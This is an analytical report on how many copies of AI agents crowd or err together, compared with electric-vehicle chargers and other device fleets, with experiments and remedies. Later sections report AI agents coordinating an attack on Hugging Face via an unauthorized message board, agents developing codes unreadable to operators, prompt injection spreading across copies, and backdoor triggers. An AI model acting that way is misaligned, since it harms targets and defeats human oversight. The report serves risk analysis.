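| GPT-5.4 mini, temperature 0.7 | 65.2 min | 94.0 min | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, temperature 1.0 | 63.9 min | 91.5 min | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 min | 70.0 min | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 min | 74.7 min | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 min | 78.4 min | 0 of 5 |
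| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92.4 min | 89.5 min | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 min | 88.0 min | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 min | 83.3 min | 0 of 5 |

Reasoning removed most of the extra travel time that the warning caused for GPT-5.4 mini, though medium reasoning did worse than low. For GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, reasoning raised the average journey under the tip alone from 68 to 92 minutes, and all five of those runs froze. In the run that the researchers examined, 88% of Luna's stated reasons under the tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, so Luna seems to have generated the warning's content without being given it.

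More reasoning does not necessarily lead copies to make different choices. Suppose drivers get a tip that one road is emptier. A driver who believes the tip takes that road, one who expects everyone else to follow the tip avoids it, and one who expects everyone else to avoid the road takes it. If all the copies stop at the same step in this reasoning, they still choose the same road. In the simulated run on a fund, by contrast, copies of DeepSeek's R1 split in the middle range because they made different assumptions about the other investors.

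Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash did not freeze, but their results are only partly reassuring. Three of the warned Claude runs fell outside the definition of freezing only because slightly more than 20% of the drivers changed road each day, and Claude's journeys already took 85 minutes with the tip alone. The warning increased the time lost to bias by 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but it also reduced variation, which hid much of the effect. Four models are too few to say how common each pattern is. No population combined different models, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing them would help.

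### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in groups of 20 for 40 days. Journeys averaged 62.0 minutes in the half of the groups that saw the previous day's travel times, and 61.8 minutes in the half that saw the tip and warning. Both averages are about the same as the 62.0 minutes expected if each of the 20 players had tossed a coin. Copies of GPT-5.4 mini in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

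People's choices balanced out even though most individuals did not choose at random. Some regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, and these habits persisted from the first half of the game to the second. Among the warned players, 11 of 120 people took the recommended road less than 10% of the time, compared with 98 of 100 copies.

The comparison favors the people somewhat. The agents' prompt asked them to consider how others might react to the same information, but the people's instructions did not. Every version of the agents' prompt included this request, so the experiment can't show how much of the avoidance would remain without it. The people could also earn a bonus for shorter journeys.

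In September 2026, another 240 people played in groups that included 5, 10 or 15 copies of GPT-5.4 mini. Everyone saw the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

In groups with 15 agents, the people did almost all they could to balance the roads. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the trip takes the agents 80 minutes and the people 40 minutes. People took the recommended road 62% of the time at the start and 95% by the last ten days.

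People did not need to know how many agents there were, because trying both roads and staying on the faster one was enough. In groups with five agents, they guessed on average that 63% of the players were AI, when the true figure was 25%. If the agents had been commuting on behalf of clients, the clients would have had the longer journeys, and the group average would have hidden much of the difference.

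In all eight sets of groups, traffic split less evenly between the two roads as the number of agents rose. The design was not fully random, however, because groups that needed more people filled up first, and the researchers completed six of the 24 groups after seeing earlier results. The game also makes it unusually easy for copies to act alike, since the two roads are identical and every driver makes the same trip. Real commuters start and end their trips in different places, which could lead even identical agents to choose different routes.

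### Matching and differing

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 13 models to compare tasks that reward copies for making the same choice with tasks that reward different choices. In the two-player games, each copy saw a table of payoffs and was told that the other player was running the same model. The copies played once without communicating, and each gave a probability for each of two to ten actions. A joint payoff scored 0 if it equaled that of the least favorable symmetric Nash equilibrium, +1 if it was the best possible and −1 if it was the worst.

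Copies often did well when they had to make the same choice. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in this game. A copy can use its own choice to predict the other copy's.

This reasoning fails in anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5. In a symmetric game with two actions, copies that chose each action with probability one half would have scored about 0, so copies of these models must have given most of their probability to the same action.

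Two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, avoided this failure. Two copies with the same information can't reliably choose different actions, so something must have distinguished them. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a convention based on those numbers could have told each copy which action to take. But they also write that the copies had no player index to break the tie, which leaves the success unexplained.

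The researchers also tested two teams of two or three copies each, leaving out the two commercial models because of cost. In a congestion game with two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5, while eight of the 11 models scored below the equilibrium. With three actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B also scored slightly below the equilibrium. Every copy had the information that it faced the same model, so the results don't show how much this information helped or hurt.

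### Language models at the El Farol bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used a version of the El Farol problem with three or four agents. In each round, an agent either requested one unit of a shared resource or stayed away, after seeing the total number of requests in the last five to ten rounds. It gained a point for requesting when there was enough or for staying away during an overload, and otherwise lost one. They did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

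With four agents and two units available, large models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and small models in 53.8%. The large models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the small ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent had decided by a fair coin toss, three or more would have requested a unit, overloading the resource, in 31.25% of rounds.

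Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models find more patterns in the recent history and therefore act more alike. They acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities written into the prompts. With three agents and one unit, cautious agents caused overload in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%. Agents that each made a request with probability one-third caused overload in 26%.

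Another of the study's results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. The study places 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs in a behavioral type whose members, on average, made requests during overloads in about 21% of rounds. If overloads occurred in 72.5% of those rounds, and at least three of the four agents made a request each time, the average for the 20 agents would have to be at least 54%. The comparison of model sizes is therefore weak evidence. The study also doesn't describe each group as copies of one model, so its results are better evidence about language models in general than about copies.

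Its measure of diversity has the same weakness as the effective number on the roads. The three optimistic agents scored 2.98 out of 3, although they overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds. The score was high because their rare decisions not to make a request did not coincide. Mori and Johnson also found that reversing 15% of final decisions at random preserved more variety than sampling at a temperature of 0.7. This is consistent with the small effect of temperature on the roads, because a random reversal changes a decision even when the model strongly favors one option.

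An earlier experiment found much milder crowding. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The copies moved one square at a time and could send messages to others nearby. Copies in the bar learned whether it was comfortable, meaning it had fewer than 12 visitors. In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance rose to this limit and then settled slightly above it. When the bar became crowded, the share of decisions to stay put inside it fell from 76.5% to 42.4%.

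These copies arrived at different times, kept their own memories and could leave as soon as the bar filled up. They therefore never had to make the same choice with the same information, and a crowd could shrink gradually. The experiment changed too many conditions to show which of these three factors mattered most. The prompt also gave the copies no goal, so a slightly crowded bar may not count as a failure.

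### A shared energy reserve

Copies can also exhaust a shared resource even when the same modest choice would serve them all well. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households that share an energy reserve. In each run, copies of one model (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) controlled all four households, and each model had ten runs per condition. Each copy had to keep its own household supplied throughout the simulation. The researchers told it in the prompt that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask it to protect the reserve.

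Each household used 10 kWh at night and had a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day, so the four together needed about 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full. All three models kept it near or above half full when it could refill by at least 11 kWh per round.

In the hardest condition, the reserve could replace at most 9.17 kWh per round. The shortfall of 1.83 kWh was less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, or about 5% of its night-time use. The copies could have switched off some flexible appliances or put more of their daytime surplus into the reserve. Instead, their early requests averaged 1.04 to 1.48 times the most the reserve could replace, depending on the model, and the reserve fell below half its capacity between rounds 5 and 7. Over the 24 rounds, its average shortfall below that level was 39% for GPT-5.4 mini, 46%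 for Gemini and 58% for Grok.

Self-interested households could have avoided this without cooperating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that such households would preserve the reserve in every condition if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would deplete it in the hardest condition, with an average shortfall of 58%. The copies therefore behaved like households that care too little about later rounds.

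All four copies could keep the reserve by making the same small cut, so they do not need to act differently from one another. Random delays or different messages would therefore not correct that impatience. Every run used copies of a single model, so the results don't show whether a group of different models would have saved more energy.

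## Where the comparison between device fleets and AI copies fails

The simulated drivers shared a road and the simulated households shared an energy reserve, so researchers could measure crowding much as an engineer measures the load on a feeder. Most AI agents do other work, such as writing code, answering customers or screening applicants, and some lessons from synchronized devices do not apply to them.

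Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) looked for harms that arise from the interaction of AI agents and not from a fault in any one of them. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, they imagined a power grid with agents at every level, from washing machines to cross-border trading, and reasoned through what could go wrong.

In the herding scenario, trading bots read an optimistic forecast of renewable output. Once the forecast passes a preset threshold, they buy electricity, and the price rises slightly. Other programs buy because the price is rising, and trade publications report the rise, which sets off more buying until the weather changes or traders take profits. More renewable output normally makes electricity cheaper, so the bots that buy on this news make the same mistake before any herding starts.

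The scenario is a thought experiment, and it resembles crowded selling more than crowded charging, because the bots' purchases reinforce the price movement that triggered them. Darius and colleagues also say they simplified the bots, which in practice may have rules for exiting their positions in time.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask which tools for managing risk in a bank's loans would work for a fleet of agents built on one foundation model. Both work for the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and they call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative. Several of the differences they find between loans and AI agents also separate AI agents from car chargers.

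### Adding up different actions

Device loads have a common unit, so their total can be compared directly with a limit. In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning*, a program that paid three households to shift their consumption cut their combined peak from 11.89 to 7.60 kW. Their limit was 7 kW, so the program removed most of the excess and left 0.6 kW.

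Now suppose 10,000 copies of an office assistant react to the same false news report. Some cancel orders, some email customers and some delete files. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into a dollar or into a broken regulation, and that choosing one only hides a value judgment inside a constant. They keep the kinds of harm separate and estimate each as

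expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

Reach is how much the agent's permissions let it affect. The probability of a harmful action grows with the length of the task. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each step has a 9.5% chance of at least one over 100 steps. Severity includes only damage that nobody can undo. If staff notice 90% of harmful actions and can undo 80% of the damage from those, 28% of the damage remains.

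The comparison with devices still works when many copies place the same kind of demand on one limited resource. Requests to a website, orders for a share and calls to Waymo's remote workers all add up as kilowatts do. But an electrical transformer has a rated capacity, whereas a company that deploys AI agents may not discover which resource they share until that resource runs out.

### Who sees the total

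A power grid has an operator that monitors total demand and pays for reserves. Most populations of AI agents have no such operator and no reserves. A business sees only its own agents, and a user sees only one conversation.

The company that provides a model comes closest to seeing how all its copies behave. Anthropic says in its published constitution for Claude models that it can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. But no provider can watch copies of an open model that run on customers' own computers. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested language models that manage a home during a power cut. One of the best performers needs about 14 GB of memory and can run on a home computer with no internet connection.

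Reserves are an even poorer match. A megawatt from a battery can replace a megawatt from any failed power station. Agents have human review, permission limits and ways to undo actions, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that these can't replace one another. For example, a reviewer with spare time can check more emails but can't restore a deleted database.

A fleet with a single owner is an exception. Waymo could count its cars' requests and had remote workers to answer them, so it had something like an operator and a reserve, but the reserve was too small on the night of the power cut.

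Darius and colleagues also imagine AI agents in the grid's control center that forecast demand and allocate reserves. If these agents ran on the same foundation model as the agents in people's homes, both could misjudge an unusual event in the same way. The operator would then hold too little reserve just when the homes behaved unexpectedly.

### Different inputs and a shared bias

Chargers on one tariff all receive the same ten prices. Copies of a language model seldom receive the same text, because businesses give them different instructions and tools, and each conversation has its own history.

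Tests by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez illustrate how widely such agents can vary. Nine models each managed a simulated home with four hours' warning, one hour's or none, and faced 15 combinations of initial battery charge, device faults and reconnection delays. The agents made mistakes that a charger sorting ten prices would not. One left an electric car charging at the default rate, so the battery reached 49% when it could have reached 69%. Another treated a disaster alert as a software bug and set out to file a report. One switched off the fridge, and one marked a dead television plug as online and then cited that status as proof that it had fixed the plug.

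Scattering actions relieves crowding, but it can hide a shared error. Suppose 10,000 copies of an assistant each estimate the cost of one repair for an insurer. Each estimate is off by a random amount, typically £200, and every copy also guesses £50 too low. On a single claim, the £50 is hard to detect beside the random error. Over all the claims, the random errors add up to about £20,000 because they mostly cancel, while the shared error adds up to £500,000. The estimates are uncorrelated around their common average, so the effective number of independent agents is still 10,000 and does not reveal the shared error.

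One change can shift the behavior of many home agents. After an automatic method rewrote their instructions, agents running on six of the nine models left more charge in the car at the end of the outage but supplied less of the power needed by critical devices, including breathing machines and water heaters.

| Model | Critical demand met, before and after rewriting | Car battery left, before and after rewriting |
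|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 96%, 85% | 16%, 20% |
| gpt-5-nano | 93%, 89% | 6%, 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95%, 87% | 7%, 15% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 93%, 77% | 15%, 20% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 84%, 62% | 20%, 28% |
| gemma-4-31b | 96%, 88% | 8%, 18% |

The test covered one home at a time, so it left out the risk of many homes responding to a shared signal, such as an outage warning. With four hours' notice and the original instructions, six models added an average of 20% to the car's battery, and the other three added 34 to 40%. The study counts the extra charge as better preparation, which is true for one home. But if a whole district received the same warning, the more capable agents would put a heavier load on the local transformer.

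Different inputs make copies of a language model less prone to crowding than chargers are, but do little to protect against a bias in the model or in instructions that many copies share.

### Agents that anticipate their copies

A charger does not account for the 100,000 others doing the same calculation, and a device fleet overshoots because it reacts late to what the crowd did the previous night. A language model can take its copies into account, but it can do so badly. The warned drivers overshot by all avoiding an empty road because of what they expected the others to do next.

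The same ability could in principle help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an argument about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent facing a close copy of itself may reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

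In the two-road example, this argument rules out choosing either road with certainty, because all the copies would then take the same one. A copy can still use the argument to set its odds of taking each road. If each copy assumed that all the others would use the same odds, it would choose by tossing a fair coin, and the average journey would be more than half an hour shorter than it was for the warned copies.

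A designer can't learn from device fleets whether AI copies will crowd together, as the warned drivers did, or split, as some investors did in the simulated run on a fund.

In home energy systems, the two kinds of controller are starting to merge. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) reports that in most such systems the language model only advises, while a conventional optimizer sets the schedule. Those homes should still concentrate their electricity use in cheap hours. In some newer systems, a language model sets the schedules for the washing machine, the dishwasher and the car, so its predictions about other homes could affect when each one draws power.

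### Messages and organized groups

Thermostats with the same schedule heat at the same time, but unlike AI agents, they can't plan together. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, counts about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack.

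The effective number of independent agents is a poor measure of this kind of risk, because cooperating agents can divide up the work. If 300 agents bought a company's shares while 300 others spread good news about it, their actions might show almost no correlation even though all 600 were carrying out one plan.

Agents can also coordinate without sending messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a study of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which the report takes as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. The algorithms needed only to watch each other's prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices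 rise.

Seeing what others choose may be enough to make language models' choices converge. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measured how far results moved from agents' independent recommendations when the agents first saw what others currently recommended. The average shift was about nine times that of people in an earlier music experiment when the social influence was weak, and four times when it was strong. Models without reasoning shifted two to three times as far as models with it. The comparison with people is rough because they had a different task.

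If a utility gave each charger a different price, the chargers would stop acting in sync. But removing a shared signal may not separate AI agents that can see or write to one another, because each agent's action can become the next agent's signal. Several AI safety methods have one model check another, and they depend on the two not cooperating.

Messages can also reduce crowding, since two agents that communicate can agree to take different roads. Darius and colleagues cite a system whose agents maintained or improved a grid's voltage stability while exchanging 30 to 40% fewer messages. Darius and colleagues worry more about agents that develop their own codes, which operators may be unable to read when something goes wrong.

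### Inputs written by an attacker

Attackers have more ways to influence a language model than a charger, because the model reads emails, web pages and documents that anyone can write, while a charger accepts little beyond a price and a few settings. Unlike electricity prices and the weather, attackers adapt to exploit a fleet's policy. Grids are attacked too, and a coordinated cyberattack in Ukraine in 2015 cut off power to about 225,000 households.

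Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions in such material as information, not as commands. A text that gets past this training in one copy will probably work on many others. It may also do nothing until a trigger appears, much as inverters behave normally until a hidden threshold is crossed, except that an attacker has chosen the trigger. Darius and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted such triggers in cooperating agents. The agents performed normally until the trigger made them take the worst available action.

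Nagaraj and Lee show why a large fleet on one model attracts such attacks. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and earns $50 from each copy. Against 1,000 copies it earns $50,000 and loses money, but against 10,000 it earns $500,000. This holds only if the cost stays the same as the fleet grows. If businesses set up their copies so differently that an attacker has to adapt the text to each, the cost rises with the number of copies.

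Attackers also prefer agents with wide access, so multiplying the average chance of compromise by the average number of accounts an agent can reach underestimates the expected exposure. If half the agents can reach 10 accounts and have a 1% chance of being compromised, and the other half can reach 30 accounts and have a 3% chance, the expected exposure is 0.5 accounts per agent, but multiplying the averages gives 0.4.

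A planner who relied on experience with device fleets would therefore underestimate this danger. Records of past failures are little help in predicting what a new attacker will try, and a year without failures may mean only that nobody has yet found text that causes one.

### When identical behavior helps

Identical timing among chargers on a crowded feeder is a problem to remove, but owners of AI agents often want them to act alike. Copies that exchange files need to use the same format, and in the stag hunt, where players do best by making the same choice, several small models did well against their own copies.

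The comparison also fails for safety rules. Anthropic wants Claude to refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever a business instructs, and nobody would benefit if some copies did something else just for variety.

Correlation can lower the chance of a disaster when a single failure is enough to cause it. Suppose 100 copies each have a 1% chance of obeying an instruction to publish a secret. The chance that at least one publishes it is 63% if they decide independently, but only 1% if they always make the same decision. The expected number of copies that obey is one in both cases, but publishing the secret a second time does little further harm. An attacker who can keep rewording the instruction will remove much of this advantage.

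People also expect institutions to treat similar cases the same way. If copies of a benefits assistant randomly approved a certain kind of claim 80% of the time, two people with identical claims would get different answers 32% of the time. Copies that always gave the same answer to the same claim would treat both people equally, though perhaps wrongly.

Variety doesn't guarantee stability either. Darius and colleagues describe a market with three kinds of trading agent: some follow trends, some bet against them, and some send misleading signals to profit from the trend-followers. The agents that bet against trends steady prices, but all three kinds together could produce one bubble after another. This is again a scenario, not a measurement, but it suggests that designers should consider how agents affect each other as well as how many kinds there are.

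### Damage that outlasts the peak

A demand peak usually passes within hours and the wires cool down, but AI agents' decisions can last much longer, partly because other agents read them.

Darius and colleagues describe this risk in welfare offices, where an early mistake about a person may spread from one agent to the next. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, and four agencies assess each of them. If the agencies' errors were independent, all four would flag about one honest applicant in 160,000. If each later agency copied the existing record 90% of the time and otherwise judged afresh, all four would flag 3.7%, or about one in 27, and the copied flags would remain after the original error had been forgotten.

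Some actions, such as leaking data or sending an irrevocable payment, can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no amount of monitoring protects against such harm and that only prevention works, such as removing the agent's ability to make the payment. Their proof assumes that a review can't catch the action before it takes effect, which isn't true where a person must approve every large payment.

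AI copies can also be fixed faster than devices. The retrofit of German solar inverters took years, but the provider of a hosted model can replace it for every customer at about the same time. The new version stops further mistakes but does not undo decisions already made, and any new error in it also reaches every customer at once.

### What holds for any population

When many agents respond to the same signal, whether they are devices or AI copies, adding more of them averages out their individual differences but not their shared response.

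An assistant might wrongly approve 1% of refund requests on most days, but 20% on the one day in twenty when a forged notice circulates. Its long-run average is 1.95%. If each copy encountered forged notices on different days, a very large fleet would stay close to 1.95% every day. Because all the copies encounter the notice on the same day, the rate on the worst 5% of days is 20%, whether there are ten thousand copies or ten million. The correlation between two copies' decisions is only 0.09, but that is enough to limit the effective number of independent agents to about 11.

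Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for the average loss in a fleet's worst cases, which stays above a fixed level however large the fleet becomes. The limit on averaging requires actions that can be counted, but they don't need a common unit, so it applies separately to wrong refunds, deleted files and canceled orders.

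## Remedies that spread agents' timing and decisions

Adding more copies does not dilute a response that all of them share, so a designer has to make the copies respond at different times or in different ways. Most of the methods that engineers use for devices have a counterpart for AI agents. The right method depends on whether the harm comes from agents crowding in time, like the timers that all start at 1 a.m., or crowding on one option, like the drivers who all take the same road. Even when a method prevents crowding, the agents may still all make the same error.

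### Random delays for chargers

If 500,000 chargers of 7 kW each start in the same second, demand jumps by 3,500 MW. If each charger first waits for a random time of up to 600 seconds, demand rises by about 5.8 MW per second instead. Halfway through, the load has a standard deviation of only 2.5 MW, so the rise is smooth. But after ten minutes all the chargers are running, and they draw the same 3,500 MW.

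Dinorwig can add more than 100 MW per second, so it could easily keep pace at first, but its full capacity of about 1,700 MW is only half of what the chargers eventually draw. Their demand would also rise about as fast as British demand did on 12 June 2026, when controllers needed every additional machine they had, and the rise would last twice as long. According to NESO, synchronized charging could cause a step of 1.7 to 3.6 GW, significantly more severe than the August 2019 incident, which cut off about a million customers. NESO expects randomization to soften such steps but warns that price-driven demand could still rise by several gigawatts in a short time.

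A delay lowers the peak only if it spreads the starts over a longer period than the task takes. If charging takes D hours and the starts are spread evenly over W hours, with W longer than D, the largest share of chargers running at once is D/W. With two hours of charging and starts spread over eight hours, the peak is a quarter of 3,500 MW, or 875 MW. With starts spread over ten minutes, all the charging overlaps. With the eight-hour spread, however, many cars would miss the cheapest hours and some would not be ready for an early departure.

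British law requires the short delay. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, drawn anew to the nearest second on each occasion. The delay applies when charging starts and whenever the power is about to change, so it also makes demand fall more gradually when a cheap period ends. The maximum must be adjustable over a network, and the charger must support delays of up to 1,800 seconds. An 1,800-second maximum would reduce the rise in the example to 1.9 MW per second.

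The owner can cancel the delay. The charger also skips it while providing a response service, in which it changes its load to help balance the grid. These changes have to happen at once, so a random wait of several minutes would make them too late.

The UK government has also proposed a delay of up to ten minutes for electric heating and home batteries where there is a risk of herding. Its *Consultation draft Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* lists the delay among the requirements for all the appliances covered. Having the function does not guarantee that people use it. In early 2023, manufacturers reported that more than 90% of charger models on the market had the required features, apart from security features, but the government's *Smart charging process evaluation findings report* found that use of the random delay still appeared immature.

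Manufacturers and market operators also see disadvantages. BEAMA, a British trade association for equipment manufacturers, wants the government to keep the delays to a minimum. In Australia, AEMO's *EV technical standards for grid operation insights for the NEM* considers both random delays and gradual increases in charging power. The increase would have to take a "punitive" time, such as five minutes, to fully remove the steps in demand. Such a rule could discourage the use of flexible loads for trading in the short-term electricity market, where a quick response to prices is valuable.

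### Jitter for software agents

Jitter is a random delay that programmers use mainly when many programs retry a failed request. Suppose a server can answer 500 requests per second and rejects the rest. If 10,000 agents retry together, the server needs 20 rounds to answer them all. Doubling the wait after every failure, a common precaution, doesn't separate the agents, because those that fail together wait equally long and retry together. With a first wait of one second and no cap on later waits, the twentieth round would come about six days after the first. If each agent instead picked a random moment in the next minute, about 167 requests would arrive per second and the server could answer all of them on the first attempt.

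Random delays also work for scheduled jobs. If thousands of assistants each have to prepare a report by 8 a.m., they can start at random times during the preceding hour. The delay matters little when nobody is waiting for the result, but it matters more when an agent has to answer a customer or stop a fraudulent payment.

Jitter protects servers, but it does not change what the agents decide. If 10,000 copies believe a forged notice and each issues a refund, a random delay of up to ten minutes spreads out the payments without preventing any. It does give a monitor time to intervene, and one who blocks payments after one minute could stop about 9,000 of them. A random delay would not have helped the warned drivers on the two roads, because journey times in that game depend on how many drivers choose each road during the day, not on when they set off.

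### Switching groups in turn

An operator can set start times by timetable instead of at random. Suppose it divides the 500,000 chargers into ten zones of 350 MW and starts one zone every half hour. If each car charges for two hours, the first zone finishes as the fifth begins, so only four zones run at once and the peak is 1,400 MW. The operator also knows each change in load in advance and can schedule power stations to meet it. After a power cut, operators can reconnect districts one at a time for the same reason.

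The timetable has to protect local transformers as well as the national grid. If each group is a neighborhood, all the cars on a street start charging together and the street's transformer carries their full load, even though national demand is steady. Groups that mix cars from different streets protect both. Owners in the last group may get the least convenient hours every night unless the operator rotates the order.

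Software updates can also be spread out by releasing them in stages. Device fleets need this precaution as much as AI services do. NESO warns that "digital contingencies", such as an IT system failure at a company that controls many customers' devices (an aggregator), could affect the grid more than traditional power-system faults.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows the harm a simultaneous update can do. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made the software read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

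CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to run an older version of Falcon, but that choice did not cover the kind of configuration file that caused the crashes. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed in that stage. The crashes were immediate, so a short pause before the next stage would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such files.

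A faulty model update may be much harder to notice. Suppose a new version of a refund assistant raises the share of wrong approvals from 1% to 1.5%. If staff check 10,000 decisions from the first stage, they should find about 150 errors instead of 100, a difference of five standard deviations. If they check only 200, they should find about three instead of two and will probably suspect nothing. Even a large first stage can miss a fault that depends on a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs at random about once a month, a week-long trial has roughly an 80% chance of missing it.

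Crowding is also hard to detect in a small first stage. Price-following cars create a new peak only when more than a certain share of households use them, so a charging program tested on 1% of homes would appear to work well. Its developer would have to watch the total load at each later stage and be ready to stop the rollout.

Staging also delays urgent repairs. CrowdStrike sent its configuration files quickly because they helped the software detect new methods of attack. A fix that reaches 1% of computers first leaves the other 99% exposed for longer. A provider that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model must likewise choose between fixing every copy at once and first checking whether the fix introduces a new fault.

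### Different thresholds and limits

Designers can also give devices different settings. Spreading the thresholds of the German inverters would have worked because each disconnection lowers the frequency, moving it away from the remaining thresholds. Different thresholds work less reliably when each response moves the signal toward the next threshold.

Suppose two markets each have 100 trading agents that sell their shares when the market has fallen by a set amount. In one market, every agent sells at a fall of 5%. In the other, the agents' limits are spread evenly from 3% to 15%. The table shows each market's total fall after all the sales triggered by an initial fall.

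| Further fall caused by each agent's sale | First fall | All limits at 5% | Limits from 3% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.06% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| 0.12% | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.12% | 5% | 17% | 17% |

When each sale moves the price only slightly, giving agents different limits reduces the larger loss from 11% to 7%, but it also causes some sales after a fall that would otherwise have triggered none. When each sale moves the price twice as much, each group's selling pushes the price past the next group's limit. A 4% fall then grows to 16%, although agents with a shared limit of 5% would not have sold. The second wave of data centers that left the American grid in July 2026 disconnected in a similar way.

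The setting being varied also has to affect the decision that causes the crowding, which is why different temperature settings hardly helped the air conditioners that Nazir and Hiskens simulated. For an AI agent, the easiest settings to vary are numerical limits in the surrounding software, such as the amount above which a payment needs human approval.

Varying a safety limit can be dangerous, however. Suppose 10,000 copies refer every refund above £100 to a reviewer, and fraudsters submit 10,000 claims for £120. The reviewers receive all of them at once. If the limits are instead spread evenly from £50 to £250, only 3,500 claims reach the reviewers, but the copies pay the other 6,500 without review. An attacker who can try several copies can also look for the one with the highest limit.

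### Different signals for different groups

A retailer can prevent chargers from all choosing the same hours, without reprogramming them, by giving customers different prices. If it divides the 500,000 cars into five equal groups and gives each group its own two cheap hours, the groups charge in turn and the load stays at 700 MW for ten hours. But the prices no longer reflect the cost of electricity at each hour, so the retailer may lose money on some groups. Customers with inconvenient hours may also ask to change groups. If they moved until one group held a third of all the cars, that group's peak would be about 1,170 MW.

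A service can send different messages or recommendations to different copies of an AI agent. The two-road experiment provides some evidence that this helps, since journeys were shortest when only a minority of the copies received the warning. The service has to match its messages to the capacity of each option, and agents that can compare messages may all act on the most attractive one. Users may also object if a service knowingly sends some of them to a worse restaurant.

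An operator can also vary what agents learn about one another. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this with ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, in six games of 20 rounds. Every copy received a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added as many as 90 links, each letting one copy see another's past actions. With all 90, every copy could see every other. They ran each condition 12 times.

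In games where the group gained from agreement or shared discoveries, more links improved the results or made no clear difference. More links made results worse in the two games where copies were tempted to let others contribute, and in a version of the El Farol bar problem. In the bar game, a copy earned 10 points for attending if fewer than seven of the ten copies came, lost 2 if seven or more came, and earned 1 for staying home. The group's total, with later rounds counting slightly less, fell from 192 with no links to 125 with all possible links.

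Both scores are low. If six copies had attended every night, the group would have scored about 821. If all ten had stayed home every night, the group would have scored 128, slightly more than the group with full information did. If each copy had tossed a fair coin, the expected score would have been about 510. Removing the links therefore did not make the copies independent, probably because they all still learned the previous night's attendance.

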